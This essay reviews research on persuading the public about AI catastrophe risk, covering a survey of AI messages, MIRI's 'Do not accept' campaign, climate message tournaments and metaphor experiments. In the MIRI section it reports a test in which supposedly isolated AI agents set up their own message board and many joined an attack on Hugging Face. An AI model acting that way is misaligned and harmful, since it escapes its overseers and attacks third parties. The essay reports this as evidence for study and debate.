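A communicator can also switch to a subject the audience already finds interesting. To find out which subjects those might be, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make them most likely and which least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. The messages were similar in length, and the researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

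This method is called maximum difference scaling. Its advantage over ordinary ratings is that people can't give everything a 4 out of 5, as they might with a list of worthy causes. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A message that people saw 100 times, and chose as best 40 times and worst 10 times, would score 0.30. One that people chose as best and worst equally often would score zero.

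Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children ranked second and performed the most consistently, so it mattered little which one people saw. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

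Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but the two are hard to separate with only three messages per theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. One badly chosen sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way.

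The larger limitation is that the scores only compare the messages with one another. Respondents had to call one message in every set the worst, even if any of the 18 would have persuaded them to sign a petition, or none would have. The ranking could have been the same if every message had been twice as effective or had no effect. The ranking shows that messages about jobs appealed to people more than messages about extinction did, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages failed.

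The test also didn't measure how likely readers thought a catastrophe was, before or after reading, and it had no comparison group. A message might rank last because it is dull, because it is frightening, or because people read it carefully and think it is false, and only the first would be a failure caused by boredom. In the experiment with fearful and hopeful articles, reading about catastrophic risks did make people think the risks were larger, an effect that a ranking like this one couldn't have detected.

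Participants also didn't have to act. They only predicted what would move them, and such predictions are often wrong. The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. People in them cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message can therefore appeal strongly to people and still lead them to retrain rather than write to Congress.

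### Changing the subject

If Anna reads an article about AI and nurses' jobs to the end, she is no longer bored, but she still hasn't heard the argument about AI catastrophe. Changing the subject therefore hasn't fixed the failure to get that argument across, though it may have helped if the goal is to influence what governments do.

Trippenbach and colleagues focus mainly on government action. They argue that public anger about a present harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, can lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe. Safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections would apply to both kinds of harm. They compare this with environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one agenda.

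They also admit that the plan could get no further than age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. Jobs are the most appealing theme but may suit the plan least, because the obvious responses to unemployment are retraining, benefits or taxes on automation, none of which would help anyone find out whether a new model would resist its operators. Concern about chatbots that harm children leads more directly to safety testing.

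A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly talk about jobs to people who care about them, but one who cares only about extinction and uses jobs as a way in risks losing the audience's trust when they find out. The campaigner could avoid this by saying early on that the same law would also address a more disputed danger.

Critics of the extinction argument worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on this question, with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried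 much more about present harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

As in the results from the pandemic, worrying about one danger did not make people worry less about another. Campaigners who talk about extinction therefore needn't fear making the public indifferent to biased software or lost jobs. But people in the experiments could express as much concern as they liked about each risk, and part of the distraction complaint is about the limited space on a newspaper's front page and the limited time on a legislature's calendar. The plan to begin with jobs also requires that people who become active over jobs later support measures against catastrophe, and the experiments don't show whether they will.

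### "Do not accept"

In November 2026 MIRI did the reverse and advertised the extinction claim directly. Its campaign, made with the agency Don't Panic, includes a film intended for cinemas, outdoor advertising in New York and a website, *Do not accept*. The site presents AI development as a contract the public never agreed to. Its terms include the claims that AI systems are already escaping control, that nobody understands how they work, and that this "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can add their names to say they do not accept.

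The campaign should help with boredom because it begins with something almost everyone has done, clicking "accept" on terms they didn't read, and suggests that the reader has a personal stake. Other campaigners have chosen a less specific message. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million campaign, funded by the Future of Life Institute, that seeks support for regulating AI and limiting the power of technology companies.

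In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), rcc, a critic on the forum LessWrong, thought the MIRI film would not convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, the film says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason to believe this, and neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence. The film appeals to viewers' feelings about human extinction, which people already think is bad, and asks them to stop superintelligence. Viewers who don't know how superintelligence could lead to extinction are moved, but not towards wanting to stop it. They would have to visit the website to hear the argument, and rcc doubted that many would do so because of an unsupported claim.

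Two readers disagreed. Caleb Biddulph replied that there are already plenty of intellectual introductions to the subject, and that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments. He thought films had made the idea of AI killing people familiar enough. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because having no ads suggests that very few people really care. rcc agreed that emotional appeals are useful but said that most people's idea of AI comes from bad customer-service chatbots, which makes a killer machine seem far-fetched.

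They were all guessing how strangers would react, and each may be right about a different audience. A reminder could be enough for someone who already accepts the argument and has stopped thinking about it. Anna might watch the film to the end and be as confused as Ben was.

Under the term about escaping control, the website describes an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is good evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems. The term about killing everyone is a much stronger claim. The first item under it is the Center for AI Safety's statement, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could agree with that, so the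 statement doesn't support "very likely".

A short film has room for one reason, though not for every premise. "Companies are trying to build AI that can outthink us, and they don't know how to keep it under control" takes a few seconds to say. It leaves out why such a system would cause harm, but it connects the fear to the request and gives a sceptical viewer a specific claim to check.

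## Which messages win when climate researchers test many at once?

Climate researchers have tested many messages against each other in the same experiment, so they often don't have to guess how strangers will react to a message, whereas the critics and defenders of MIRI's film did.

Ranking messages by their effects in separate studies can mislead. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* points out that such studies may differ in their samples, recruitment, tasks, questions, statistics, location or time of year. The usual unit of measurement, the standard deviation, can also distort the comparison. Suppose two messages each raise belief by 3 points out of 100, but one was tested on students whose answers had a standard deviation of 10 points and the other on a more varied public with a standard deviation of 30. The effects are 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations,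 so the first message looks three times as strong, although both moved people equally far.

A tournament avoids this by randomly assigning people from one sample to one of many messages or to a shared control group, then asking everyone the same questions. The common questions make the messages comparable, and the control group shows whether even the best message had any effect. The ranking of 18 messages about AI had no control group.

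The message that scores highest in a test of many tends to look more effective than it is, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 17 messages all raise support by exactly 3 points, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 1 point. The highest estimate will average nearly 5 points, so one message will look better than the rest even though all 17 work equally well. Larger samples reduce the problem.

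### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Researchers proposed 36 messages, which the organizers narrowed to 11. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

| Message | What participants read or did |
|---|---|
| Close to home | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect their community |
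| Letter to a child | Wrote to a child who would read the letter in about 2055, describing what they had done for the planet |
| Letter from the future | Wrote to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Frightening facts | Read a bleak account of the consequences, with pictures |
| Successful campaigns | Read about people who had solved environmental problems together |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree |
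| What others think | Guessed how many people in their country call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
| Growing trend | Read that more and more people are taking action |
| Working together | Read a flyer inviting them to join their fellow citizens |
| Way of life | Read that climate change threatens their nation's way of life |
| National loyalty | Read a patriotic appeal beside a picture of their flag |

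The winner depended on what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Measure | Best message | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, such as that climate change seriously threatens humanity (0–100) | Close to home | +2.3 points |
| Policy support | Nine policies, such as carbon taxes (0–100) | Letter to a child | +2.6 points |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | Frightening facts | +12.1% |
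| Effort | Pages completed of a tedious number task, each of which paid for a real tree | None | No increase |

In the number task, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and could stop whenever they liked. The messages that did best on belief, policy support and sharing all appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, so a campaigner who chose a message for its effect on belief would probably have led people to do less.

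The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the number task came after the other three measures, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each message, some of the reductions remained, but five other messages seemed to increase tree planting. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people were randomly assigned a message but chose how long to spend on it.

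In a linked experiment, academics predicted the messages' effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how an advertisement about AI will change people's behavior.

### Frightening facts and doubtful readers

The frightening message told people who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It made people more willing to share the tip about meat, including those who generally didn't believe in climate change. But it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. A campaign that counted only shares would have judged the message a success and missed the lost support among doubtful readers.

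Those readers may have rejected a conclusion because it distressed them, as David did, or they may have decided that the writer was exaggerating. The effect on policy support would look the same either way.

Other messages also worked differently depending on what people believed beforehand. Belief rose most among people who were unsure. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so many participants had little room to increase. Three messages (close to home, letter from the future and successful campaigns) raised belief even among people who started below 35. Most of the messages that increased policy support did little to raise it among these skeptics, although the letter to a child worked at nearly every level of initial belief. The invitation to work together made the strongest skeptics up to 12% less willing to share the tip.

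The researchers estimated each person's initial belief by subtracting the message's estimated effect from their later answer, rather than asking about it before showing the messages. This probably made little difference because the effects were small, but asking directly would have given better evidence.

The tournament's website lets users look up results for particular groups. The consensus message, for example, raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The 63 countries, 11 messages and four outcomes give 2,772 such comparisons, and many will look striking by chance. Romania had 411 participants, or about 34 for each message. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 5 points. Vlasceanu and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a local strategy before relying on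 it.

### Two American tournaments

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents and measured more of people's behavior. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and said that taking part makes people happier. It raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6 points. Follow-up analyses suggested that it worked mainly by increasing people's sense of efficacy.

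Different messages worked best for the two most demanding actions, writing to a representative and donating. In the control group, 41% of people wrote a letter, which the researchers delivered. An appeal to protect the American way of life multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise that share to about 47%. Donations rose most after a message about keeping American nature pure and sacred.

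In the 63-country tournament, the purity message was about polluted national parks and the flag message was about patriotism, but both appeal to what psychologists call "binding moral foundations". So a campaigner who reads that such appeals are effective still doesn't know what to write.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between parties. None of the ten increased donations. According to an online summary of the megastudy, the message about scientific consensus raised belief most, by about 3 points, but lowered donations by about 4 points.

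The two American tournaments had different results for donations, and it isn't clear why. Their results for political action were more alike. The appeal to the American way of life produced the most letters in one, and a similar appeal raised political intentions most in the other. But the successful messages in the study by Voelkel and colleagues changed several things at once, such as patriotism, disgust and how relevant the issue felt, so it's hard to say why they worked and even harder to write an equivalent message about AI.

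### How small is the average effect?

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments, with 76,033 participants in total, that compared a message with a control group. Messages meant to strengthen people's views on climate change had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 53% of it. The effect on policy support was 0.01, which is practically zero. The effects were similar for liberals, moderates and conservatives.

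No type of message did significantly better than the others, but this comparison was weak because some types appeared in only three or four experiments. The tournaments were much better at detecting such differences.

Messages meant to create doubt had a larger effect, −0.29. Rode and colleagues suggest that people cling to hopeful information. Alternatively, most participants may have already known the case for worrying about climate change but heard fewer of the objections. Messages that presented both sides had an average effect of only 0.01. In the AI Impacts poll, adding objections even reversed the effect.

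Changing the justification for climate policy made no consistent difference to support for it in two experiments with 1,664 Americans (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016, *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*). Participants read that climate policy would reduce the risks of climate change, help the economy, build stronger communities or improve health. The justification also made no consistent difference to their plans to change their own behavior or their willingness to act as environmental citizens, and it didn't help among skeptics either.

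The experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Even with 400 people in each of two groups, the standard error would be about 0.07 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average effect Rode and colleagues found. But the results count against the idea that a simple change of subject has a large effect. Bernauer and McGrath think people arrive at such experiments "pre-treated", because they have already heard many competing claims about the climate. One more paragraph changes little, except perhaps for people who know little about the subject or have no firm opinion.

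### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of showing people the message. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only 25% responded, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

*Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports a longer follow-up. American adults read a message about scientific agreement, and about 40% of its effect remained 26 days later. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, the share left after *t* days would be

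share left = 0.4^(*t*/26)

By that formula, about 4% would be left after 90 days. But the effect might instead have dropped quickly in the first week and then held steady at 40%, and a single follow-up can't show which happened. A campaign would need to repeat its message often in the first case but not in the second.

For AI, the evidence is thinner, because the Harvard survey and Johanna's experiment measured only immediate reactions.

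### What carries over to AI?

The public has heard about climate change for decades and about AI catastrophe mostly since 2023. If climate messages are weak because of "pre-treatment" (people have already heard them), messages about AI should have larger effects. The Harvard results fit this, since the people who had heard least beforehand changed their views most. Objections to the AI argument should also have larger effects, and the advantage over climate messages will shrink as more people hear the argument.

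Climate change also has measured trends and past disasters. The message that worked best on belief drew on these by describing recent events near the participants' homes. A writer on AI can describe break-ins and worrying tests, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so messages that depend on past events should change beliefs about AI less.

Disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe should also weaken appeals to expert agreement. And because of that disagreement, a message that raises people's estimates more isn't necessarily better, since the higher estimates may not be more accurate.

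Fewer people have a party position to defend on AI than on climate, but whether this makes AI messages more persuasive is unknown. Climate messages moved Democrats and Republicans by similar small amounts, so party loyalty may not be what limits their effect. A prominent campaign could also lead the parties to take positions on AI that they didn't have before.

We also don't know how long the effects would last. People without firm opinions may be easy to persuade, but they could change their minds again after reading an opposing article.

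Even a tournament about AI would not show which remedy suits which failure unless it sorted people by why they were unpersuaded. Suppose one participant in ten is like Ben, and a clearer explanation raises belief by 20 points among people like him but no one else. The average rises by 2 points, nearly as much as the most effective message for belief did in the 63 countries. The organizers would report a small effect and might drop the explanation, although it was what one group needed. Sorting people by prior belief would not solve this, because Ben, Carla, David and someone who rejects the argument on its merits might all start with the same low level of belief.

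Anna would probably not appear in the results. Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded 29% of the 83,927 people who completed the 63-country study for failing an attention check or the practice round of the number task.

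## How do metaphors change what people believe?

The messages in the climate tournaments gave people different facts, reasons and tasks. A metaphor can change what people conclude from the same facts. It describes one thing, which researchers call the target, as a more familiar thing, the source, so that people apply what they know about the source to the target. Extended analogies and parables count as metaphors here. For example, *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* explains that if life is a journey, difficulties are obstacles and choices are branching paths.

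### What carries over

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of this process called structure mapping. It predicts that people will transfer relations between objects, especially relations that belong to a connected system of causes, and ignore features of a single object, such as its color or texture.

Take the claim that greenhouse gases are a blanket around the Earth. A blanket is soft, which has nothing to do with the atmosphere. The relation that matters is

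slows(blanket, heat leaving the sleeper) → slows(greenhouse gas, heat leaving the Earth)

The sleeper's body keeps producing heat, but the heat leaves more slowly, so the sleeper gets warmer. Readers who know this can infer that the Earth gets warmer too, without being told. They can also draw other conclusions, some of which will be wrong.

| What people know about blankets | What they may infer about greenhouse gases | Is it true? |
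|---|---|---|
| A thicker blanket keeps you warmer | More gas makes the Earth warmer | Yes |
| A blanket produces no heat | The gas needn't produce heat to cause warming | Yes |
| You warm up until you lose heat as fast as you produce it | The Earth warms until it loses energy as fast as it receives it | Yes |
| A blanket around a cold drink keeps heat out | The gas keeps the sun's heat out | No, it lets most sunlight through |
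| A blanket works mainly by holding warm air still | The gas stops warm air from rising | No, it absorbs infrared light |
| You can throw a blanket off | People can end the warming whenever they like | No, much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
| A blanket is cozy | Warming will be pleasant | No, this is a surface feature |

Most of the false inferences also come from relations, so ignoring surface features isn't enough to prevent them. Only someone who knows how the atmosphere works can tell which relations hold there. A writer with that knowledge can prevent two of the mistakes by describing a blanket that lets sunlight in and that nobody can quickly take off.

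What a metaphor compares something to also affects what people infer. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the example of economic problems. Calling them a storm suggests that nobody can control them, while calling them a disease suggests that politicians may be able to cure them, but neither metaphor is evidence about what politicians can do.

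### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether people draw such inferences about a social problem. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus or wild animal in a city. For the virus, people wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach better hygiene. For the animal, they wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

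In one study, 485 students read a short report on crime in a fictional city. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. When the researchers asked how to reduce crime, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others proposed social reform, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphors influenced even people who couldn't remember them. If readers don't notice a metaphor's influence, they can't easily correct for it when it misleads them.

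In the second experiment, a single word produced a similar gap. But there was no gap when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. This fits Gentner's theory, because people who see a word on its own have nothing to map it onto. The metaphor's position also mattered. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into the police or prisons before recommending anything. When it came last, it made no difference, perhaps because people use a metaphor to interpret what they read after it.

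*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. The experiments added a neutral version that called crime a "problem" and asked people to rank five policies. None found an effect of the metaphor. In the two that also measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read.

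In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied to Steen and attributed the conflicting results to one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. With this coding, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group put an enforcement policy first. With the old coding, the virus group had done so more often.

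The new ratings justify the change, but the result is fragile because it reverses when one answer moves to another category. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4.4 points in a sample of this size about one time in six. The effect was statistically significant only in a model that also controlled for factors such as age, sex and politics. The clearest difference was in support for neighborhood watch itself, which 32% of the virus group and 20% of the beast group chose first.

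Thibodeau and Boroditsky then avoided the ambiguous policy by asking 521 people to choose between police patrols and education. The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | People | Favored enforcement after "beast" | Favored enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
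| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment (old coding) | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

They report the last result as significant because 54.4% of choices matched the metaphor, more than the 50% expected by chance. Comparing the two groups directly gives slightly weaker evidence, since chance would produce a gap that wide about 8% of the time. In 2011 they had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the 2015 experiment the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the metaphor's effect.

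A German experiment with 115 people was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016) call their result a successful replication in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, but they used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance, and left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. The later experiments are much more consistent with a small effect than with the original 18-point difference, and they don't rule out an effect of zero.

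### Averages across many metaphors

The crime experiments tested only one pair of metaphors. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) combined studies that compared metaphors with literal language, and found a correlation of 0.07 between using metaphor and attitude change, or about 0.14 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09, or about 0.18 standard deviations.

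The correlation in the 2002 analysis rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when a message used a single new metaphor early, didn't extend it, and applied it to a familiar subject. The crime experiments also found that metaphors work better early in a message. But AI catastrophe isn't a familiar subject to most people, so a communicator shouldn't expect an effect that large. The 0.42 estimate is also much less certain than the overall average because it applies to a combination of so many conditions.

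Brugman and colleagues combined 91 experiments on political subjects, with 34,783 participants, and found that metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Metaphorical words alone had an effect of only 0.04. The effect was 0.22 when the whole message followed a metaphor's logic, as when a news story treats an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls, possibly without using any metaphorical words. Such a story also gives readers different information from a story about the candidates' policies, so the 0.22 may partly reflect the information rather than the metaphor.

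Brugman and colleagues found that metaphors changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10) and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. They counted an effect as positive if people moved in the direction the metaphor implied, even if the metaphor misled them. The results therefore suggest that metaphors may help change beliefs about AI, but not that they would make those beliefs more accurate.

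The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.11. Smaller studies found larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies that find nothing. Experiments in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations and other outlets, though that difference could be due to chance. But a method for estimating how many studies are missing identified only one, and adding it didn't change the average.

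### New and familiar images

A novel metaphor might make readers pay attention, or it might distract them. For *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) wrote a fictional newspaper article urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two invented countries. Depending on the version, the article warned that a whole region could be "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (a novel one) or "involved" in it (literal language).

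In the first experiment, 331 people read a 310-word version of the article. Those who saw the novel metaphors rated the text's quality higher than those who read literal language (5.63 against 5.28 out of 7), but they didn't support the policy significantly more. The second experiment used a 159-word version, which nearly doubled the share of metaphorical words to 13.4%. Among its 301 readers, neither ratings of the text nor support for the policy differed significantly between the metaphorical and literal wording.

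The third experiment repeated the second with 608 people and a plan registered in advance. This time the novel metaphors lowered agreement with sending in troops, which averaged 4.89 among people who read them, 5.38 with conventional metaphors and 5.36 with literal language. The gap is more than a third of a standard deviation, larger than the average benefit in any of the meta-analyses. The abstract omits this result and describes novel metaphors as helpful to readers. That claim is based on an indirect effect, in which people who found the phrases newer also liked the text more and supported the policy more. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because the researchers didn't randomize how new the phrases seemed.

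The researchers never randomized text length, and the density of metaphors changed along with it, so the results don't establish that new images work in long texts and backfire in short ones. Length also can't explain why the second and third experiments, which used the same text, had different results. How new the images seemed may matter more. In the first experiment, readers found only two of the five novel metaphors newer than the conventional ones, whereas in the other two experiments they rated the novel metaphors as newer overall. A communicator with an original image should test it against plain language before building a campaign on it.

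### When a metaphor helps one outcome and hurts another

People often describe cancer as an enemy to fight. Ahrens and colleagues cite research that linked war metaphors for illness to a more positive view of patients. They also cite research by the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz that linked these metaphors to more fatalistic beliefs. Hauser and Schwarz concluded that battle metaphors undermine cancer prevention and treatment without making people more vigilant.

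Structure mapping suggests why thinking of cancer as an enemy could hurt prevention. People defeat an enemy by attacking it, but they reduce their risk of cancer partly by limiting things, such as red meat. Limiting something has no obvious counterpart in a battle, so people who think of cancer this way may not think to do it.

The same problem could arise when campaigners call climate change a war or a race. Calling it a war makes sacrifice seem reasonable, but a war needs an enemy, and most people contribute to the warming themselves when they drive or heat their homes. Calling it a race conveys urgency, but a race has a finish line, so people who hear that the world has missed a temperature target might infer that the race is over, although each further fraction of a degree still matters. A metaphor could therefore make a problem feel more urgent while making people feel less able to do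 anything about it.

### Which failures could a metaphor help with?

The best argument for metaphors is that they help people understand. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or as a moving crowd. The short greenhouse text that Taube and colleagues tested also taught people something about warming, but nobody tested the same text without the comparison, so the learning may not have come from the metaphor. Ahrens and colleagues found no effect on comprehension in any of their experiments, but their questions were about stated facts, such as whether the two countries shared a border. Ben understands the stated facts but is missing a step, so he needs a metaphor that includes it.

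There is less evidence that a metaphor can make a strange claim seem possible. In the third foreign-policy experiment, people who read conventional metaphors rated the article's claims about aging undersea internet cables as more plausible (5.15 out of 7) than people who read literal language did (4.78). The second experiment used the same text and found no such difference. Even if the effect is real, the metaphors added no evidence about the cables. A familiar comparison would give Carla a reason to believe in AI catastrophe only if it showed her a real similarity she had overlooked.

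A metaphor could also raise or lower fear. David might feel less helpless if he thought of AI as a disease that doctors can treat rather than a storm that nobody can stop. The link between battle metaphors and fatalism suggests that the choice of metaphor can matter, but none of the crime or foreign-policy experiments measured fear.

As for boredom, *When the Medium Is the Message* (2024), a meta-analysis of advertisements in unusual media, found that they work better when they use surprise and metaphor. But novel metaphors in the newspaper article didn't make people enjoy it more in any of the three experiments, and in the third they enjoyed it slightly less than the literal version. Those readers were also paid to finish the article, whereas Anna can stop reading at any time. An experiment that tested whether a metaphor would keep her reading would have to let people quit.

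## Do metaphors about AI risk make beliefs more accurate?

A metaphor that keeps Anna reading, or shows Ben the step he missed, could still mislead them about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Experiments on other topics found that metaphors move beliefs a little in the direction they imply, whether or not that direction is correct. Experiments on descriptions of AI have measured attitudes and understanding, but not whether people's estimates became more accurate. Until somebody measures that, readers can at least check which of a metaphor's inferences hold.

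### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and noted what each one leads policymakers to emphasize. The table lists some of the analogies.

| AI as | What policymakers may emphasize |
|---|---|
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| A black box | Opacity and lack of accountability |
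| An alien | Incomprehensibility and deception |
| A pattern-matcher ("autocomplete on steroids") | Bias, mimicry and fundamental limits |
| A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, and proliferation |
| A frontier | Danger and opportunity in a place with few rules |
| A pollutant of society | Damage to the reliability of online information |

Not all 55 are metaphors. AI is software, for example, and calling it a "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" is a literal claim that people can dispute directly.

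People can draw wrong conclusions from an analogy, even if, as Maas argues, the analogy itself can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. In copyright lawsuits, plaintiffs have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Critics answer that current models store no such copies, and compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. The two comparisons lead towards opposite rulings, and choosing between them depends partly on what the model actually stores.

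Another of Maas's examples is whether researchers should publish AI systems that criminals could misuse. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, because they can fix it. Thinking of AI research in the same way may lead someone to overestimate how much openness helps defenders, because a population that falls for convincing fake messages is much harder to "patch" than a program.

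Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, used a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies to sort metaphors into 49 types for analyzing debates about AI policy. Stone warns that calling AI development a race draws attention to speed and away from safety. Stone also describes metaphors as highly persuasive when speakers choose them strategically, but the small average effects in experiments are a reason to doubt this.

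Ordinary people mostly compare AI to unthreatening things. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked almost 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 what AI is like and why, and got 11,790 usable answers. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief. About 2% described a living thing that grows, perhaps beyond human control, but none of the 20 main groups of answers compared AI to a species that displaces another.

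People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. This doesn't show that the metaphors changed anyone's trust, since an illustrator who already distrusts AI has reason to call it a thief. The survey ended before AI agents became widespread, so "tool" may be a less natural answer now.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

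Yudkowsky and Soares open every chapter of their book with a parable (Miller, 2025, *Book Review*). *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) describes several. In one, each species has its own god, and the gods compete for dominance. An obscure ape god announces that he has already won because his species can think, which baffles the gods of smallpox and scorpions. Another, six pages long, describes alien birds that care about the stones in their nests, to show that an intelligent creature may not share human values. In a third, the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish without knowing that guns exist.

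Some readers found the book clarifying. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the prose but says the parables often convey their point. Someone who had already read several popular introductions to AI wrote in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* that the book mostly supplied the simple, clear argument they had been missing. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the audiobook's performance of the parables but still objects to the book's main claim. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between saying that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with today's techniques and that everyone dies if somebody builds it at all.

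Others thought the stories replaced the argument. Ball found them shallow and complained that the book never explains why safeguards would inevitably fail. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the case "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and says a claim this extraordinary needs evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, worries about superintelligent AI herself, but found that many of the examples didn't quite make sense. She objects that the book spends whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want, but only two sentences in the introduction on the idea that AI will leap quickly from below human ability to far above it, and never explains why it would. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't depend on such a leap.

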